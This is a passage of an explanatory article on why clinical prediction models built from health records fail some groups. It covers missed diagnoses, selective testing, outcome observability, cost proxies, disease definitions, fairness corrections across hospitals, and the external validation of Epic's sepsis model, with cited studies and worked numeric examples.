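Some of these people may not have had the disease, since one abnormal value does not establish a diagnosis. UK Biobank repeated the measurement in 23 people who had a diabetes-range HbA1c the first time and were still undiagnosed, and only 43% were in that range again.

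Jeong and colleagues then trained models to select undiagnosed people for testing. They trained one on recorded diagnoses and another on the blood results, using the same predictors. Among the 10% of people with the highest predicted risk, the model trained on diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia. Part of this gap arose because the second model was also trained on a different group, participants without a diagnosis. When the researchers kept the group the same and added the abnormal blood results to the recorded diagnoses, the model trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than the model trained on both.

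For diabetes, non-white participants accounted for the gap. The model trained on diagnoses selected 26% of non-white participants without a diagnosis for testing and found 32% of the undiagnosed cases in this group. The model trained on blood results found 89%, but it did so by selecting 74% of them for testing. Some of this difference may come from the test, since HbA1c can be higher in South Asian and Black people at the same blood sugar. For anaemia, non-white participants and people in the most deprived areas were more likely than others to have a diagnosis, so it is risky to guess which group's cases are missing from the records.

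Waiting for later diagnoses does not always solve the problem. Among people whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrolment, 48% already had HbA1c in the diabetes range when they enrolled. A model that flagged them at enrolment would have detected existing diabetes rather than predicted it. Of four anaemia models, the one trained on diagnoses over the next five years was the best at predicting later diagnoses but the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

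### Diagnoses that exist only for tested patients

Researchers use the term *selective labels* when the outcome is known only for patients whom someone chose to test. Analysts then have to decide how to handle the untested patients.

Many researchers count untested patients as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) shows that this is dangerous when doctors test some groups less than others at the same level of risk, because the less-tested group appears healthier, as group B does above.

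The alternative is to train only on tested patients. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that such a model can in principle learn the correct risks. But as with selection into the records, this fails when doctors decide whom to test based on signs of disease that are missing from the data.

As a result, a model can rank patients backwards. Suppose a heart condition affects 10% of people and never shows on an electrocardiogram (ECG). Doctors test for it in most people with an abnormal ECG, but in people with a normal one mainly if they have worrying symptoms.

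| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Tested, with the condition | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Tested, without the condition | 45 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Risk among tested people | 53% | 10% |
| Risk among untested people | 5.5% | 10% |

A model trained on tested people would learn that a normal ECG means high risk, even though a normal ECG goes with lower risk among untested people. This is Berkson's bias again, with people selected by testing instead of by hospital admission.

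Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this pattern in emergency department patients. They trained three neural networks on the ECGs of patients whose coronary arteries doctors had examined with a catheter. The networks predicted who would then have a stent or bypass operation, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. They then applied the networks to 65,854 visits in which patients had neither a catheter examination nor a stress test. In these visits, the networks predicted major cardiovascular events within 30 days worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

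The outcome changed between the two tests, and not every event in an untested patient results from a missed coronary problem. But a second experiment suggests that selection matters too. Schubert and colleagues trained more models on patients in Chongqing, China, who had all undergone the catheter examination, and applied them to the same untested patients. Models for three types of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71. A model for unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, had an AUROC of 0.31. The tenth of patients with the lowest scores from this model had an event rate of 34.3%, compared with 5.7% for the tenth with the highest. A model for all four conditions combined was little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.52.

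Weighting can help only if the analysts know why doctors ordered the test. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) reports simulations in which a model's performance was overestimated when mainly easy cases had labels and underestimated when mainly hard cases did. Weighting the labelled patients recovered the true performance. In Schubert and colleagues' simulations, weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversed ranking. Weights that included the doctors' other information prevented it, but hospitals seldom have all of that information in a usable form.

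### Outcomes at another hospital

Even a correct diagnosis may be recorded only by another provider. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, which describes a model built at a hospital in Taiwan, counts patients as readmitted only if they returned to that hospital, so those readmitted elsewhere are counted as not readmitted.

In the Duke University doctoral thesis *Outcome Observability in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Prediction Models*, Yan (2025) defines *observability* as the probability that an outcome appears in the records, given that it happened. Yan calls a difference in this probability between groups *differential observability*.

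Yan estimated observability, the share of readmissions that the records capture, for patients with kidney failure at Duke's hospitals in North Carolina. Duke's records showed a readmission within 30 days after 25.1% of 5,564 hospital stays. Claims to Medicare, the US public insurer that covers most such patients, include readmissions to any hospital. The statewide rate in these claims was 30.5%. Duke's patients differed from the state's, so Yan weighted the claims to match Duke's patients on age, sex, race, length of stay and diagnoses. This lowered the expected rate to 27.4%, giving an estimated observability of 25.1 / 27.4, or 91.6%.

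| Group | Readmissions that Duke's records captured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 98.0% | 91.3% to 107.9% |
| Women | 83.9% | 77.4% to 90.5% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 92.6% | 90.2% to 103.5% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 79.9% | 68.5% to 91.8% |
| Hispanic | 57.2% | 31.2% to 84.1% |

The Hispanic figure comes from only 93 stays, so it is very uncertain. The method assumes that the weighting removes every relevant difference between the two sets of patients. The claims covered 2014 to 2018 and Duke's records 2015 to 2022, so a change in readmission rates over time could distort the estimates.

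Differential observability makes it hard to decide which predictors to include. Suppose groups A and B in the example are the same size and otherwise alike. A model that leaves out group membership predicts 15% for everyone, which understates both groups' risk by a quarter. A model that includes it predicts 18% for group A, which is nearly right, and 12% for group B, which is much too low. But when the models are checked against recorded outcomes, the second looks perfect and the first looks biased.

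Yan's simulations gave the same result. When a characteristic affected only whether the records captured an outcome, adding it to the model cut the apparent gap in calibration between groups from 37 percentage points to almost nothing, while the true bias became more unequal. The difference in AUROC between the groups stayed the same, so it didn't reveal the problem. But if the characteristic affects the true risk, the model should usually include it. Developers can't distinguish these situations using the records alone, so they need outside knowledge, for example that people who live far from a hospital often go to a closer one in an emergency.

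### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Sometimes the records do not contain the outcome, so developers choose a stand-in, or *proxy*. The best-known example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help was meant for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted healthcare costs.

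In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. They used the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

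Black patients in the study cost slightly more per year, at $8,442 compared with $7,540, but they were much sicker, averaging 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2. They had fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the bias to unequal access to care, so the health system spends less on Black patients at a given level of illness. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimates their needs.

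The researchers then worked with the algorithm's developer to address the problem, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the case to explain why developers should ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) reanalysed data released by Obermeyer's team and found that leaving out some predictors can make such a tool both more accurate and fairer. A predictor that improves the forecast of cost because it reflects access to care can make the forecast of need worse.

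### Three definitions of diabetes

Analysts who want to predict diabetes itself still have to define it. They commonly use a billing code, an HbA1c of at least 6.5%, or a prescription for a diabetes drug. These definitions can classify the same person differently, as four invented patients show.

| Patient | Code | High HbA1c | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has diabetes, controls it with diet | Yes | No | No |
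| Has diabetes, but nobody acted on the test result | No | Yes | No |
| Has diabetes, diagnosed elsewhere, well controlled on metformin | No | No | Yes |
| Takes metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome, no diabetes | No | No | Yes |

Accepting any of the three finds every case but also counts the fourth patient. Requiring two of the three finds nobody.

Conderino reviewed how well the definitions in use match doctors' notes and other information in patients' charts. In a network of New York practices, codes alone found 87% of diabetes cases, and adding HbA1c and drugs raised this to 94%. At Vanderbilt, only 65% of patients whom codes identified as having type 2 diabetes had it. Requiring evidence from at least two sources raised the figure to 81%. But this stricter definition has its own bias, because people who seldom see a doctor rarely have two kinds of evidence. Conderino warns that it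 could miss diabetes among people on low incomes.

A disease definition can also work at one hospital and fail at another. One based on outpatient diabetes drugs found 89% of cases at the University of North Carolina but only 13% at the Medical University of South Carolina. Conderino suggests that the two institutions may have coded or stored their drug data differently.

Diabetes is still one of the easier conditions to define. *Cross-validation of comorbidity items in two national databases* compared French insurance data with a registry of 5,971 patients starting treatment for kidney failure. Of the five conditions it examined, diabetes had the best agreement and cancer the worst.

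### When a change of definition looks like a failed model

Suppose a developer trains a model at the first hospital using the drug definition and tests it at the second. The true prevalence of diabetes is 20% at both, the patients are alike, and nobody without diabetes takes the drugs. Recorded prevalence is 17.8% at the first hospital (89% of 20%) and 2.6% at the second (13% of 20%), so the model will appear to overestimate risk almost sevenfold. Recalibrating it to the second hospital's records would make its predictions far too low.

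The AUROC will fall too, because many supposedly healthy patients at the second hospital have diabetes. If the recorded cases are a random sample of all cases,

measured AUROC = (1 − h) × true AUROC + h × 0.5

where h is the share of patients without a recorded diagnosis who have the disease. (A recorded case and an unrecorded one are equally likely to have the higher score.) Here h is 2.7% at the first hospital and 17.9% at the second. A model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would score 0.84 at the first and 0.79 at the second.

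*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that differences in what hospitals record are an important source of dataset shift, because those records depend on each hospital's staff, instruments, test ordering and financial incentives. Studies of sepsis, for instance, may define it by billing codes or by clinical criteria.

To tell a change of definition from a real model failure, analysts can apply the same definition of diabetes at both hospitals, then repeat the evaluation with other definitions. If the model overestimates risk by a factor of seven when diabetes is defined by drug records, but not when it is defined by HbA1c results or diagnosis codes, the drug data are the likely problem. Analysts can also compare the share of patients with a high HbA1c who have a recorded diagnosis at each hospital, though this covers only patients whose HbA1c was measured.

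The most informative check is to read the charts of patients with high predicted risks but no recorded diagnosis. In this example, among patients with a true risk of 50%, the second hospital would have recorded diabetes in only 6.5%. Reviewers with complete information would find it in 47% of the remaining patients. If the model had failed, they would find it in far fewer.

### Finding the missing cases

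Linking a hospital's records to insurance claims or to other hospitals' records can recover outcomes that happened elsewhere, but it cannot find a disease that no doctor has diagnosed. It also assumes that the other source is complete and that matching works equally well for every group.

Chart review can find cases that staff noted but did not code, though its value depends on the disease. Among UK Biobank participants with signs of kidney disease who never received a diagnosis, 70% had a later abnormal result in their primary care records, so a reviewer could have spotted them. For diabetes, the figure was 26%. Chart review misses people whom nobody tested, because the evidence is not in their charts.

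Testing a random sample of the target population avoids this problem. Suppose the analysts test 500 people from group B and find that 100 have diabetes, 60 of whom already had a diagnosis. They can divide the group's predicted risks by 0.6, the share diagnosed, which corrects the average from 12% to 20%. Because that share is estimated from only 100 cases, its margin of error puts the corrected average between about 17% and 24%. The method assumes that people who agree to the test resemble those who refuse, and that the share diagnosed is about the same throughout the group.

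Without such a sample, analysts have to model the under-recording. The simplest methods assume that recorded cases are a random sample of all cases, which can be far from true. When Jeong and colleagues sorted participants with diabetes-range HbA1c by their predicted chance of having a diagnosis, the share who had one ranged from 20% in the lowest tenth to 98% in the highest.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues use the stage of disease at diagnosis instead. Doctors tend to find disease at a later stage in groups they test less often. The method, a *hidden Markov model*, assumes that each person has no disease, early disease or late disease, and never returns to an earlier state. From the recorded tests and stages, it estimates how fast the disease progresses and how often doctors test different kinds of people. It then estimates who would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested everyone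 as often as a well-monitored reference group. The researchers train the final prediction model on these estimated outcomes.

The study applied its new method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. People with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period. Among people without diabetes, a standard model predicted too few cases (observed-to-expected ratio 1.55), and the new method brought the ratio to 1.01. But the "observed" cases included those the method had filled in, so this result cannot confirm that the correction is right.

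The simulations are better evidence because the researchers knew which patients had the disease. The method improved the ratio in the under-tested group from 1.34 to 1.01 when its assumptions held. When the simulated test missed 5% to 10% of cases, the ratio improved only to 1.20. When the disease progressed faster in the under-tested group, the method wrongly attributed some of the late diagnoses to a lack of testing and overestimated the risk, with a ratio of 0.90.

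## Why a model that is accurate on average fails some groups

Missed diagnoses are one reason why a model can work worse for some patients than for others. There are several more, and overall performance figures tend to hide all of them. Suppose 5% of the people with diabetes in a test set belong to one group. The model detects 50% of the cases in that group and 85% of the rest, so its overall sensitivity is

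0.05 × 50% + 0.95 × 85% = 83%

The group's sensitivity is 35 points below everyone else's, but it lowers the overall figure by less than two points.

### Small groups are hard to test

Analysts can calculate sensitivity separately for each group, but this only helps if the group has enough cases. If a group has 20 cases and the model detects 16, the sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 92%. The model might be missing two in five cases or one in twelve, so 20 cases are too few to tell whether there is a problem.

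Analysts need about 250 cases to narrow the margin of error to five percentage points either way. If 10% of the group has diabetes, they must test the model on 2,500 of its members. If the group makes up 5% of patients, that requires about 50,000 records.

Researchers often leave small groups out of their comparisons. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) used an addiction treatment dataset with nine racial categories, but compared only White and Black patients because many of the other groups were too small. According to *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing clinical risk models, a finding of no disparity can mean that there is none, that the auditors checked the wrong characteristics, or that the group was too small for the test to detect one.

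Analysts who check many groups may also find differences that aren't real. If a model works equally well in 20 groups and analysts test each one separately at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will seem to differ.

### Finding the cause

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) lists sparse data, badly specified models, dataset shift and biased sampling as possible causes of unequal performance. Analysts need to know the cause because a remedy for one may not work for another.

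If the training sample has too few patients from a group, the model's predictions for them will be unstable or will mostly reflect patterns in other patients. Adding more patients from the group should fix this. Analysts can check whether too few patients is the cause by adding them in steps and seeing whether performance in the group keeps improving.

Adding more patients from a group does not fix a model's errors if the same predictor values carry a different risk in that group. Suppose that among people with a body mass index of 27, 20% of one group have diabetes, compared with 10% of everyone else. If the group makes up 5% of the training sample, a model that cannot distinguish its members will predict a risk of 10.5% for everyone. Raising the group's share to half changes the prediction to 15%, which is still too low for the group and is now much too high for everyone else. The model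 needs group membership as an input or, better, a predictor that explains why the risks differ.

Predictors can also be noisier in one group, for example because its members get care at several hospitals and each hospital has only part of their history. Suppose the model's AUROC is 0.80 in other patients. If gaps in the records add enough random error to double the variance of the group's scores, the AUROC in that group falls to 0.72, by the bell-curve formula given earlier. Linking the hospitals' records would reduce this error, but adding more patients with the same gaps would not. More data also wouldn't help if doctors miss more cases in the group, because the new records would contain the same mistakes.

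A lower AUROC can also be harmless if the group's members all have similar risks, as in the clinic that saw only older people with obesity.

### Kidney injury in women

*A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury* (Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network developed at DeepMind to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, in hospital patients. The researchers trained it on the records of 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, about 94% of them men. It predicted 55.8% of all episodes up to 48 hours ahead, but the figure was 56.0% for men and only 44.8% for women. Because so few of the patients were women, the overall figure was almost the same as the figure for men.

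Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, tested whether adding women would close the gap. DeepMind's model was not public, so they built an approximation using decision trees and the records of 278,813 veterans. They tested it at the VA and at the University of Michigan's hospital, where half the patients were women. They then trained the model further on Michigan patients, adding 10 trees to the original 160, and retested it at both sites.

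The gap was largest for severe injury, which usually means that creatinine, a waste product in the blood, has risen to more than three times the patient's normal level. *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models* (Cao, 2024), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, gives these AUROCs for severe injury.

| | VA women | VA men | Michigan women | Michigan men |
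|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on veterans | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.827 |
| After further training at Michigan | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.855 | 0.886 |

Adding women to the training data cut the gap at Michigan from 0.064 to 0.030, but at the VA the gap grew slightly, from 0.128 to 0.138. Cao and colleagues conclude that the small number of women in the original training data cannot fully explain why the model performs worse in women.

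Cao and colleagues also checked whether the two hospitals' patients were too different to compare. They selected Michigan women who resembled the women veterans in average age, share of White patients, and rates of kidney disease and heart failure. The updated model's AUROC in this group was 0.856, almost the same as for all Michigan women. They therefore suspect that the VA treats or monitors women differently, although the two groups could still differ in characteristics other than the four they matched.

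Training on more women veterans might still help, because all the women added in the experiment came from Michigan. The further training didn't help male veterans either. The VA results for women are also uncertain. Only 94 women in the VA dataset developed severe injury after admission, and about a fifth of the women were in the test set, so the AUROC of 0.711 rests on roughly 20 cases. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.652 to 0.770. The AUROC for women is well below the figure for men, so the gap is probably real, but the small drop after further training could easily be due to chance.

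The gap between women and men was much smaller when the original model predicted kidney injury of any severity. At Michigan, its AUROC for this task was 0.848 in women and 0.844 in men. Cao and colleagues found no differences between racial groups, perhaps because a fifth of the veterans were Black. *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, which studies a different kidney injury model for intensive care, reports AUROCs of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both sexes.

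### Changing the racial mix of the training data

Researchers can measure the effect of under-representation more directly by varying a group's share of the training data. *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions* (Thomsen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with data from 101 White and 104 Black Americans with type 1 diabetes, who had worn a sensor that recorded glucose every 15 minutes for up to 12 weeks.

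For each participant, Thomsen and colleagues trained 11 neural networks to predict glucose an hour ahead from the previous hour's readings. Each network learned from 100 other participants, and the share of White people among them rose across the networks from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The researchers then tested the networks on the participant's last week of data. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in mmol/L.

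| Training data | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| All Black | 2.04 | 2.05 |
| Half Black, half White | 2.03 | 2.05 |
| All White | 2.01 | 2.06 |

Switching the training data from all Black to all White participants increased the error for Black participants by 0.04 mmol/L relative to the error for White participants. This difference was statistically significant but only about 2% of the typical error. When the researchers adapted each network to the participant's own earlier readings, the difference shrank to 0.02 mmol/L and was no longer significant.

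Age mattered far more. The error was 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults, and the gap was still 0.41 mmol/L after the networks were adapted to each person. Children's glucose may be harder to predict. A lack of data is probably not the main reason for the gap, since children made up 40% of the participants.

The networks were too inaccurate for real use. Thomsen told Brown (2025), in *How a small artificial intelligence tweak could make diabetes care fairer*, that an average error of about 2 mmol/L would not be safe because normal fasting glucose is around 5 mmol/L. But the experiment shows that an unrepresentative training sample does not always do much harm. Glucose may change from hour to hour in much the same way in both groups. A model that relies on test orders or diagnosis codes could be more sensitive to the racial mix of its training sample, because access to care affects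 those predictors.

### Fairness corrections at new hospitals

Developers can also adjust a model's training to make its error rates more equal across groups. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such corrections still work when a model is used on data from new places. They trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston to recognise an enlarged heart, two other conditions, or the absence of any abnormality. They then tested the networks on five other collections of X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

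With ordinary training, the networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The networks' internal representations of the X-rays contained information about age, sex and race, and gaps in error rates were larger where this information was easier to recover. Some corrections gave more weight to groups on which the network did badly. Others penalised the network if a second network could work out the patient's group from its internal representation. Both could close the gap in Boston with little loss of AUROC.

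A smaller gap in Boston did not reliably mean a smaller gap elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic. In five, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals, and in three more, fairness in Boston was only weakly linked to fairness elsewhere. AUROC was much more consistent, as networks that ranked patients well in Boston generally did so elsewhere.

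One neural network was trained at Stanford to identify X-rays with no abnormality. At Stanford, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the difference was 3.2 points, because the error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men. No correction at Stanford could have removed this gap, because the rates there were already almost equal.

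Equal error rates can also conflict with calibration. If a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups but diabetes is more common in one, flagged patients in that group are more likely to have it, as with the hospital and the area. A doctor who treats all flagged patients alike will overtreat the group where diabetes is less common. Yang and colleagues found that, among networks for detecting the absence of any abnormality, those with more equal error rates tended to have less equal calibration.

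Developers who cannot test at the new hospital may do better to choose the network that contains the least demographic information. Across 42 tests at other hospitals, this gave smaller gaps between groups on average than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. But Yang and colleagues warn against removing all such information when it is medically relevant, as sex is for breast cancer.

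### Choosing the cohort

Some errors come from decisions analysts make before they fit the model. A 2025 experiment, *Can we develop real-world prognostic models using observational healthcare data?*, measured the effects of choosing which patients to include and how to define the outcome. The researchers fitted 475 logistic regression models to predict nine outcomes, including heart attack and stroke, in seven databases of insurance claims and health records.

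The researchers defined the patients in three ways: people with a healthcare visit in 2017, people who had a flu vaccine that year, and everyone in the database on 1 January. They also used three or four definitions of each outcome. For example, one definition of a heart attack accepted any diagnosis code, and another required a code from a hospital stay. They tested each model on every combination of patient group, outcome definition and database for the same outcome, and focused on the 237 models whose training data had at least 1,000 cases.

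Changing the patients or the outcome definition within a single database had little effect on AUROC. It became unstable only when the database changed, whether or not anything else did. Calibration was unstable whenever any of the three changed.

A model can be poorly calibrated for a new set of patients because the outcome is more common in some sets of patients than in others. People who visit a clinic tend to be sicker than the insurer's registered population as a whole, so a model trained on visitors will usually overestimate risk in that population. The error will be larger for a group whose members see a doctor only when they are very ill, because the visitors from that group differ more from the rest of it.

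### Removing patients with incomplete follow-up

Another problem is that nobody knows whether patients who change insurer partway through the year had a stroke after leaving. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have a true one-year stroke risk of 10%, spread evenly over the year. After six months, 100 people leave group A and 400 leave group B, for reasons unrelated to their health.

| | Group A | Group B |
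|---|---|---|
| Strokes in the records | 95 | 80 |
| Risk if analysts count leavers without a recorded stroke as healthy | 9.5% | 8.0% |
| Risk if analysts remove leavers without a recorded stroke | 10.5% | 12.9% |
| True risk | 10% | 10% |

Removing these patients inflates the risk because it keeps people who had a stroke before leaving but drops those who did not. Counting them as healthy causes a smaller error in this example. The 475-model experiment also kept such patients, based on earlier work that found a few wrong outcomes do less harm than the bias from removing people. But both choices create a false difference between the groups. Survival models avoid this by counting each person only for the time they were under observation, as long as leaving is unrelated to risk.

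Removing people without a test result can be worse. If 20% of a group has diabetes, and doctors have tested 80% of those with the disease but only 30% of the others, then 40% of the patients who remain will have diabetes.

### Balancing cases and non-cases

When a disease is rare, developers often train on equal numbers of people with and without it, or give the cases extra weight. In a *case-control* sample, for example, they take every case and an equal number of people without the disease. This can help a model learn the signs of a rare disease, but it makes the predicted risks too high:

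learned odds = w × true odds

where w is how much more weight each case gets than each non-case. Balancing a population in which 10% have diabetes requires a w of 9. A patient with a true risk of 10% then gets a predicted risk of 50%, and one with a true risk of 2% gets 16%. AUROC does not change. Balancing probably explains the heart model in Boston whose predictions looked as if half of its training patients had each condition.

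Dividing the predicted odds by the weight w corrects the risks if the developer used the same weight for everyone. If the developer balanced each group separately, each group needs its own correction factor. Suppose 20% of one group has diabetes and 5% of another. The weights are then 4 and 19, so if two people, one from each group, both have a true risk of 10%, a model that includes group membership will predict 31% for the first and 68% for the second.

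In case-control samples, the people without the disease may also come from a different clinic than those with it. The model may then learn to recognise the clinic, as the pneumonia networks recognised the hospital, and no correction factor can fix that.

### One threshold for everyone

Using a single threshold treats people unequally when the model's calibration differs between groups, as it did in the earlier example, where doctors missed more cases in group B than in group A.

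Even when the risks are accurate, a model can be useful at a given threshold in one group and useless in another. Analysts measure usefulness with *net benefit*, which subtracts the harm of false positives from the number of true positives:

net benefit = true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)

where t is the threshold. (Analysts usually divide the result by the number of patients.) A clinic that acts at a risk of 20% accepts four unnecessary interventions for each necessary one, so each false positive costs a quarter of a point.

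Suppose half of a group of 1,000 patients will have the outcome, and missing one of them is as bad as treating four people unnecessarily. Treating everyone gives a net benefit of 500 − 500/4, or 375. A model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 20% gives 475 − 400/4, which is also 375. The model avoids 100 unnecessary treatments but misses 25 patients who needed treatment, so using it is no better than treating everyone.

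Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, found this pattern in a model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery, defined as a new prescription three to six months later. The model came from Stanford, where 14.7% of patients had the outcome. When they applied it to 397,150 VA patients, 34.3% of whom had the outcome, its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70.

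For VA patients as a whole, the model was more useful than treating everyone when the risk threshold for treatment was above about 20%, but for those who had taken opioids in the year before surgery, the threshold had to be above about 50%. The model was poor at ranking these patients by risk, with an AUROC of 0.63, and underestimated their risk when it predicted less than 60%. Retraining on VA data raised the overall AUROC to 0.82 but did not remove the disparity.

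The right risk threshold for an intervention depends on its benefits and harms. Naderalvojoud and colleagues say that patients with previous opioid use "required" a threshold of about 50%, but this does not mean that doctors should wait for a 50% risk before helping them. A patient with a 40% risk may need help whatever their history. If an intervention is cheap and safe, such as extra counselling, the result suggests offering it to all patients with previous opioid use without consulting the model. The researchers suggest training separate models for patients with and without previous use, which might rank patients within each group better.

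### Using race as a predictor

Including race in a model is more controversial. Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms*, compared three American diabetes scores, only one of which uses race. They calculated each score for 9,987 adults in a national health survey who had no diagnosed diabetes, then compared the average predicted risk with the number of new cases in national surveillance data over the next eight or nine years.

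| Score | Uses race | Predicted ÷ observed, White | Predicted ÷ observed, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIC | Yes | 2.31 | 1.22 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test | No | 9.51 | 5.05 |
| Framingham Offspring (1999–2000 survey) | No | 1.4 | 0.75 |

The Framingham ratios come from rounded percentages. The score predicted diabetes in 7% of White and 6% of Black participants, but the surveillance data showed 5% and 8%. The very high ratios for the Prediabetes Risk Test are less meaningful, because the test selects people to screen for prediabetes as well as diabetes and does not forecast new cases.

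In all three scores, the ratio was about 1.9 times as high for White people as for Black people. So neither including race in a score nor leaving it out guarantees equal calibration. The comparison may exaggerate the disparity. The Black survey participants were about five years younger than the White ones, which lowers the Black participants' predicted risk in the two scores that use age, but Cronjé and colleagues present the surveillance rates as age-adjusted.

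The case for including race is that a model without it may underestimate risk in the group that most needs help. In the body mass index example, a model that left out group membership predicted a 10.5% risk for people whose risk was 20%. If the difference in risk is real and no other predictor captures it, including race makes the predictions more accurate for both groups.

The case against using race as a predictor is that it often stands in for other things, such as income and access to care. Yang and colleagues point out that its link with disease can therefore vary between places and over time. The link between sex and disease can also vary, even though the biological effects of sex are clearer. According to *Sex bias in prediction and diagnosis*, one score for kidney injury after heart surgery adds as many points for being female as for having heart failure. But an analysis of 28 studies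 with nearly seven million patients found that hospital-acquired kidney injury unrelated to heart surgery was more common in men. A model that applied the surgical score's adjustment to all hospital patients would probably predict less accurately.

Including race in a model can also make the effects of unequal treatment look like medical facts. *The Need for Ethnoracial Equity in Artificial Intelligence for Diabetes Management* (Pham, Gamble and colleagues, 2021) discusses a score that estimates the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. Critics faulted the score for using race. If past care made success less likely for Black women, a low score could discourage doctors from offering them the option. Under-diagnosis can cause a similar problem, since a model that includes race can learn to rate a group with many missed cases as healthy.

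A model can still use race when race is left out of its predictors, because neural networks can infer it from an X-ray. Better information about the causes of a difference between groups, such as income or family history, can make race less necessary, but hospitals often lack this information. For the regional hospital, a sensible first step would be to give blood tests to a random sample of each group. If the tests show that people with the same predictors have the same risk in each group, then a difference in the hospital's records reflects who gets diagnosed or who enters the records. Adding race would then build that error into the model.

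## What happened when sepsis models were used across hospitals

The causes of failure described so far often act together, and the best-documented example is a commercial model for sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs also occur in many other illnesses.

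Epic Systems, a leading supplier of health record software, released the first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. The model is a logistic regression that gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it several times an hour. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

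### The Michigan test

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital. The AUROC was only 0.63. The counts below use an alert threshold of 6, which is within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
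| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

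Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had not tuned the system as a hospital would before using it. Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have missed more than 67% of cases and could not have changed the AUROC.

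The alerts may have been useful at other hospitals despite the low AUROC in Michigan. *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* (Siwicki) describes a study by MetroHealth, a Cleveland health system, and Case Western Reserve University in which the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

### What counts as sepsis

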